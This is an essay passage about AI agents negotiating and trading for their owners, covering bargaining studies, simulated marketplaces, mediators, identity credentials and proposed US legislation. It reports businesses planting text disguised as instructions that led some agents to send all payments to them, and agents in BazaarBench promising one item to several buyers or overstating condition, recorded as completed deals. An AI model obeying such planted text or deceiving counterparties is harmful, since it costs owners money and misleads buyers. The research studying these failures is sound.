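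Later studies also found that opening offers had too much influence. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often worked out what the other side wanted, yet the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much the two sides cared about price. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never found out that this buyer could pay at most $25.40 while another could pay $40.11. After training, the agent tested all three buyers before choosing one, so better training may correct the bias.

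Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses try to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used the disguised text. In a market with even a few dishonest businesses, the owners of those agents could be worse off than if they had no agent.

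### Owners with weaker agents

The price gap in Project Deal also appears in earlier research. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The researchers told the buyer's agent its owner's budget and the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost.

The researchers compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent. The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Sellers' revenue fell by 7% to 14% when they used a weaker agent, while buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more.

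An unequal outcome can still be adequate. In these cases, a buyer represented by GPT-3.5, one of the weakest models, got an average discount of 3% from a seller represented by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 6% for a buyer with an agent as strong as the seller's. Someone who would otherwise pay the full price is better off with either agent.

That verdict assumes that sellers don't change their list prices. Suppose a car costs $30,000 and buyers with strong agents start getting 6% off. A dealer who wants to keep receiving $30,000 from them would raise the list price to about $31,900. Buyers with strong agents would then pay the same as before, buyers with weak agents would pay about $31,000, and anyone without an agent would pay about $1,900 more. Because the researchers fixed the list prices, they couldn't test whether this would happen.

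Some agents also made mistakes that cost their owners money regardless of which agent they faced. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its owner's budget 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 3% for most of the stronger models. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers' agents also bargained less when their budgets were larger, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. An owner can therefore lose money by telling an agent how much they can afford.

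These models are old, but newer ones also get unequal results. In a simulated supply chain described in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed.

Agents can also differ in what they choose to buy. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels in New York. On identical tasks, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. Phi-4 Mini gave much more weight to review scores, so its more expensive choices were not simply mistakes, but its user might not value those scores as highly. In the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model was willing to pay almost five times as much as the largest for an extra point in a hotel's review score. Someone who chose a cheaper model could therefore end up paying more for hotels.

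Five small models picked the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered, so a booking site could usually decide where their users stayed by changing the order.

### Markets with newer models

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up to Project Deal, replaces the volunteers and their belongings with simulated ones. It ran three second-hand markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. It then ran saved copies of each market for another week with 20 of the agents switched to one of five test models.

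All five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers, although their ordinary instructions told them to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. In 15% of the test agents' sales, the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition, but the platform still recorded a completed deal. When the researchers told the agents to complete a certain number of deals by a deadline, attempts to promise the same item twice rose from 71 to 107. An owner who only wanted a quick sale could give a similar instruction without meaning to cheat anyone.

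When the researchers told the test agents to exploit other traders, the share of bad sales rose to 33%, and to 55% for GPT-5.4. The platform's completion rate fell only from 86% of deals to 83%. A market can therefore have a high completion rate even when many buyers get nothing, or something worse than they paid for.

Cheating was profitable mainly because buyers' agents approved deals they should have rejected. The test agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when instructed to exploit others. Wang and colleagues then recalculated these earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would notice a problem and refuse to pay. The averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18, which eliminated almost all the gain from cheating. Project Deal had some of this protection because its participants were colleagues who met in person to exchange their goods.

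Sellers' agents may also mislead buyers without being told to. *Toolflation* (2026) studies markets for software tools, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the buyers. It reports that sellers' agents distort these markets by tailoring their descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. If so, a careful owner can't protect other people just by not asking their agent to cheat.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) includes the human comparison that Project Deal lacks. It uses double auctions, in which many buyers and sellers post bids and offers at the same time. Prices settled less reliably at the level where supply meets demand when agents traded than when people did. The double auction is one of the simplest and best-understood market designs, so this result weakens the case for assuming that agents trade at least as well as the people they replace.

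### From a small market to a large one

Together, these experiments support the claim that agents can find trading partners and agree on sensible deals with very little effort from their owners. In a small market of mostly honest people, that is probably better than having no market. The experiments provide much less support for the claim that millions of agents would leave people better off than they are today.

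One reason for doubt is that the markets studied were small. Project Deal had 69 participants and the largest Magentic market had 100 customers, while Meta counts more than 10 million Muse accounts. A larger market gives each agent more options, and agents in Magentic Marketplace chose worse when they had more options. It also gives people and businesses more requests to handle, and the volume of requests made welfare collapse at full adoption in the contractor simulation.

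Incentives also change outside these experiments. Project Deal's participants were colleagues who would see each other again, and none of them ran a business that depended on beating the agents. The market lasted a week, so nobody had much time to learn the agents' weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive and that companies might learn to optimise for agents' attention. Bansal's team tested some forms of manipulation, but neither the agents nor the businesses in its simulation learned from earlier rounds, whereas real businesses would keep the tactics that worked.

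Simulations are also easy to misread. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examines a simulated market in which rules for agents seemed to bring large benefits. The result depended heavily on the software around the models, and sellers' profits did not change consistently with the incentives the researchers gave the sellers. This is a reason to doubt precise welfare figures from any single simulation, including figures that make agents look bad.

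A better test would vary the share of people with agents from town to town and measure how everyone fares, including people without agents and the businesses that deal with them. In the plumber example, this test would show the fall from 75% to 51%, which a comparison of users and non-users misses. A company could run part of this test by launching its agent in some towns before others, but it would also need data on people who are not its customers.

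## Rules and intermediaries that change the equilibrium

When a bad outcome is an equilibrium, no owner can escape it by picking a different agent, so someone has to change the game. A mediator is a third party that does this, such as a marketplace, an agent provider or a government. It can remove options, change their payoffs, send owners signals, control what owners know, or decide who counts as a participant. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should step in when owners choose their agents, before the agents interact.

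### Banning a tool

In the contract game, both owners end up with cheap models, and Player 2 also pays for a tool that looks up market prices. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but Player 1's payoff rises from 3.90 to 4.62 and Player 2's falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

The ban costs Player 2 0.05, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Player 1 gains 0.72, so a payment of 0.10 from Player 1 to Player 2 would leave both better off than before the ban, with payoffs of 4.52 and 3.95. The platform would have to make the payment part of the rule, since Player 1 has no reason to pay once the ban is in force.

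A ban also requires control over what agents can use. A marketplace can block agents from its own price data, but it can't easily stop Player 2's agent from looking up prices elsewhere. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that banning legitimate tools can discourage innovation.

### Promised payments and contracts

In another of the paper's examples, two owners each choose a format for their agents' messages. Player 1 has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language, while Player 2 has a weaker model and prefers structured messages. If the formats differ, the agents can't work together.

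| | Player 2 picks language | Player 2 picks structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 picks structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching pairs of formats are equilibria, but the owners may not reach either. In a third equilibrium, each owner picks their favourite format with probability 7/12. Their formats then clash 51% of the time, and each owner's average payoff is only 0.92.

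A mediator can fix this by promising to pay 8 to any owner who picks language when the other picks structured. If Player 2 picks structured, Player 1 now gets 6 from language and 3 from structured. If Player 1 picks structured, Player 2 now gets 6 from language and 5 from structured. Language is now each owner's best choice whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator pays nothing.

However, the owners must believe that the mediator would pay, and mistakes cost the mediator money. If Player 2 picked the wrong format one time in 20, the mediator would pay out an average of 0.40 per negotiation. The scheme also settles on the format that Player 1 prefers.

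Owners can also arrange payments between themselves. In the booking game, Ana gains 1 by grabbing. If she and Ben sign a contract that makes anyone who grabs pay the other 1.5, she loses 0.5 by grabbing. Tewolde and colleagues had language models propose contracts like this, vote on them and then play. Scores averaged 0.80, where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, compared with 0.07 without contracts.

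Contracts also widened the gap between agents' scores. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. The gap between the two models was 0.69, up from 0.27 without contracts.

The same study tested mediators that act for any player who asks. In the booking game, such a mediator could announce that it will hold back for both owners if both delegate to it, and grab for anyone who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 3 by delegating and 2 by grabbing. If Ben grabs without delegating, she gets 2 either way. Delegating therefore never leaves her worse off, and the arrangement needs no payments.

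Scores with mediators averaged 0.70 and rose to 1.00 when successful models became more common. But it is still an equilibrium for both owners to ignore the mediator, because neither gains by delegating alone.

### Shared signals and selective information

A coin toss can make the choice of format fair. The mediator tosses a coin and tells both owners to use language if it lands heads and structured messages if it lands tails. Each owner's average payoff is 4, and neither gains by disobeying. If the coin lands heads, for example, Player 2 gets 3 by using language and −2 by switching to structured messages. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

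A coin flip could also decide whose agent holds out over Ana's piano. Every sale would go through, so owners would average 50 each. But a coin flip can't help with the booking game, because an owner assigned to hold back still gains 1 by grabbing. A signal can help owners choose between equilibria, but it won't stop them from making a dominant choice.

A mediator can also choose how much each owner learns. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe developers who each decide how adventurous to make their agent. Each developer wants to match users' tastes, which only the platform knows. The platform also wants some variety, so it gives each developer a slightly different estimate of those tastes, with errors that cancel out across the group. With two developers, one estimate is too high and the other is too low by the same amount.

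The road experiment gives some support for this approach, since warning 5 of 20 agents about crowding worked better than warning all or none. But the platform in Madmon and Tennenholtz's example deliberately tells each developer less than it knows, and the developers have to trust its reasons for withholding information.

### Thirteen bargaining models

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried two forms of mediation on the bargaining data from GLEE. Restricting both owners to Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11%.

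That result also depended on removing an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays on the list, the game has another equilibrium in which both owners pick it and do worse than with no restriction. A platform therefore needs good data on how the remaining options interact before it bans anything.

The other scheme, mentioned earlier, keeps every model available and raises the combined payoff by 30%. The platform recommends a pair of models, chosen at random with fixed odds from five possible pairs, and offers vouchers that owners receive only if both follow the advice. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff, leaving a net gain of about 20%. More than 90% of the voucher money goes to the owner whose agent makes the first offer, who would otherwise gain by switching models.

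Subtracting the full cost is cautious, because the vouchers transfer money from the platform to the owners rather than destroying it. The models' age is a bigger limitation, because it makes the specific recommendations of little use now. A working mediator would have to remeasure the payoffs whenever owners adopted new models.

### One person, one place

A mediator also needs a way to count the people it is dealing with. If Ana's agent can register nine subagents as separate customers, she can get around a limit on requests or bid in an auction under false names.

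*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiers that an agent can carry between platforms and use to sign its deals. A clinic can use them to recognise an agent it has dealt with before. Identifiers alone don't limit how many agents one person can use, because Ana can create ten identifiers for ten agents. To enforce a limit, the clinic must be able to tell which agents belong to the same person.

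Shahidi and colleagues point out that requiring people to log in doesn't stop them from then handing over to an agent, or from opening another account after a platform bans them. Proof of personhood is stricter because it checks that each account belongs to a different person. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of BrightID, which verifies people through their connections to already verified users, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris and turns its pattern into a unique code.

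In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a version designed to protect privacy. A later paper, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), explains that an issuer gives the user a credential, which online services accept as evidence that the user is a real person. The user presents it through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The clinic could then learn that Ana's agent represents a real person who isn't already on the waiting list, without learning who she is.

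| Measure | What it makes harder | How people could get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent identifier** | Disowning earlier deals | Create another identifier | Businesses can track an agent's activity |
| **Log-in** | Anonymous use | Open another account | The platform sees what the user does |
| **Personhood credential** | Posing as several people | Borrow or buy someone else's | People who can't or won't enrol lose access |

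In the waiting-list example, a limit of one place per person would save most of what the owners spent on subagents. The limit can work even if people can evade it by renting a stranger's credential. When everyone else has one place, a second place raises an owner's share from 1/10 to 2/11, a gain of about 0.08, so few people would rent a credential that cost more than that.

The plumbers could use the same method to enforce a free quota of requests, which owners could otherwise evade by running several agents. But a quota would give someone with a burst pipe no better chance of a reply than someone with a dripping tap.

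Proof of personhood has drawbacks. People whose iris data is stolen can't change their irises as they would a password, and an issuer that refuses someone a credential could shut them out of many services at once. A system like BrightID may be hard to join for people who know few of its members. Shahidi and colleagues think these systems need mass adoption to make much difference, but a clinic that demands a credential before most patients have one will turn away real patients along with the extra subagents.

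Even a perfect identity system would leave Ana and Ben with their original problem, because they have one agent each and both agents grab.

### Records that follow an agent

Reputation can discourage grabbing if an agent can't easily discard its record. In the booking game, Ana's agent gains 1 the first time it grabs. If switching to a new identity reduces its payoff by less than 1, it can profit by grabbing, abandoning the old identity and starting again. Tying reputation to a verified person prevents this, but then one bad agent can damage its owner's standing for years.

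Tomašev and colleagues suggest recording reputation in verifiable credentials. A marketplace signs a statement about a seller, the seller's agent stores it, and a buyer's agent checks the signature. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it. Buyers still have to trust the marketplace and know what the statement measures.

One suggested credential would certify that an agent had completed a transaction. Buyers in the *BazaarBench* simulation would have learned very little from it, because the platform also recorded bad sales as completed deals.

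Agents may also respond badly to accurate records. In Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. An agent facing such models might do better by discarding a good record. If agents instead distrusted everyone without a record, they would shut out honest newcomers.

### Markets designed for agents

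Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect agents to trade with one another in a network of digital markets, which they call a sandbox economy. They worry that it will develop by accident, with little to keep a crash among agents from spreading to the rest of the economy. One remedy they consider is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

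A separate currency also allows auctions in which wealth doesn't decide who wins. In one proposal, which follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, everyone gets the same number of credits, and their agents bid for scarce resources. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover credits than their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits, and a dental appointment and a restaurant table are up for auction. The appointment is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben, while the table is worth 20 to her and 60 to him. Ana gets the appointment for 41, and Ben gets the table for 21. Ana values the appointment and her remaining 59 credits at 129, and would value the table and Ben's remaining 79 credits at 99. Ben values the table and his credits at 139, and would value the appointment and Ana's credits at 99, so neither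 wants to swap.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal credits, more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part. A fair division can also produce less total value than an unequal one. If people could freely sell their credits for cash, wealth would start to decide the auctions again.

Tomašev and colleagues also discuss "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for work towards public goals such as limiting climate change. This could give agents a reason to produce benefits that no single owner would pay for. But someone has to choose the goals and measure progress, and agents might learn to improve the measure without achieving the goal. The researchers concede that mission-oriented policies have not yet delivered results in many areas where people have proposed them.

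The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme on enforcement. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes tools that would let agents make secure agreements without an intermediary. With one such tool, Ana could show a lender her financial history and get proof that the lender had deleted it after making a decision. Agents could also bind themselves to future actions, which would make the conditional commitments discussed earlier more practical.

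ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. The programme will centre on an "Arena", a physical site where agents run organisations in a small economy and sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

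These tools could make promises easier to enforce, but agents would still have to agree on what to promise. The second version of the thesis no longer includes game theory as a core research area. Better tools for making agreements could also help sellers collude, and the thesis lists hidden communication among agents' new capabilities.

### Restraint by default

Providers could reduce some of the harm without waiting for a new market. For example, a provider could prevent its agents, by default, from reserving tables at many restaurants and cancelling later. Most users would probably never change that default.

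A provider that restrains its agents alone risks losing customers. In the earlier model with many owners, an owner gains 1 by grabbing, and everyone loses 2 times the share of agents that grab. Suppose two providers each have 40% of the market. If one lets its agents grab, its users gain 1 and lose 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2. If both do, their users gain 1 and lose 1.6, for a net loss of 0.6. The providers therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement between them would need outside monitoring. Competition authorities might also object, since rivals who can agree to restrain booking could also agree to limit discounts.

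Tewolde and colleagues note that cooperative prompts and training depend on users and providers being willing to adopt them. In their one-off games, GPT-4o cooperated more than the other models and died out once successful models began to spread. Owners can also override a cooperative default by telling their agent to act selfishly. Selfish prompts had this effect on some models in the shared-target game.

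### Duties of loyalty in law

US lawmakers have focused on whether agents serve their owners. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) explains that the draft would prohibit large platforms from offering "double agents", assistants that work for the platform at the user's expense. An Amazon customer could bring her own agent, and if she used Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in her interests.

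Senator Warner's draft would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to give authorised agents access. It would also bar those agents from selling personal data or using it for advertising, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reported that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents. He released the draft for comment before introducing a bill. Goodman notes that it relies on some things that don't exist yet, such as reliable ways for agents to understand a consumer's interests and for consumers to understand what agents do.

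Courts would also need a way to recognise when an agent has been disloyal. Loyal Agent Evals, a framework for testing agents against legal duties, used 40 consumer scenarios in an April 2026 run.

A duty of loyalty would help with hidden commissions and biased recommendations, but not with the booking dilemma, where loyal agents cause the problem. It could even discourage restraint, because a provider that told its agents to hold back for strangers' benefit might be breaking a strict duty to Ana. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting owners consent to restraint in advance, or by setting limits that apply to every agent.

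A second proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns harm to outsiders. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. It could make companies that build or run agents liable, in some cases criminally, when those agents hack other systems. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Liability for hacking would do little about legal behaviour such as sending too many requests, where each agent causes only a tiny share of the harm.

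### The case against intervention

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the argument that markets for agents may correct themselves as people learn and adapt. Whether they do depends on whether an owner can gain by changing alone. When copies of one model crowded onto the same road, any one driver could have saved time by using a different agent. Owners in that position have good reason to switch, so a regulator could reasonably wait. In the booking game, an owner who changes alone loses 1, so people with more experience learn to keep grabbing.

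Central control can also perform worse than competition. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic study in which a planner who controlled most of the vehicles couldn't both serve each driver's interests and withstand competitors, and the best overall result required competition.

New rules can also harm people whom the mediator left out of its calculations. The price tool in the contract game costs Player 2 about 0.91. If all of that is spent on computing, the ban saves it. But if the tool costs almost nothing to run and the 0.91 is its vendor's profit, the total including the vendor is 8.71 with the tool and 8.47 without it. The ban then lowers the total by 0.24, although it appears to raise it by 0.67 when the vendor is left out. Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend including such outsiders as players when the stakes are high enough.

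Mediators have interests too. The company best placed to restrict everyone to one family of models may be the one that sells them, and it could choose the family that earns it the most. Shahidi and colleagues raise the possibility that a platform that supplies its own agents could use its rules to shut out rival agents. A mediator without its own products can still take money from people who want to influence its rules. In the contract game, Player 1 would pay up to 0.72 for the ban on the price tool, but the vendor would pay up to 0.91 to prevent it.
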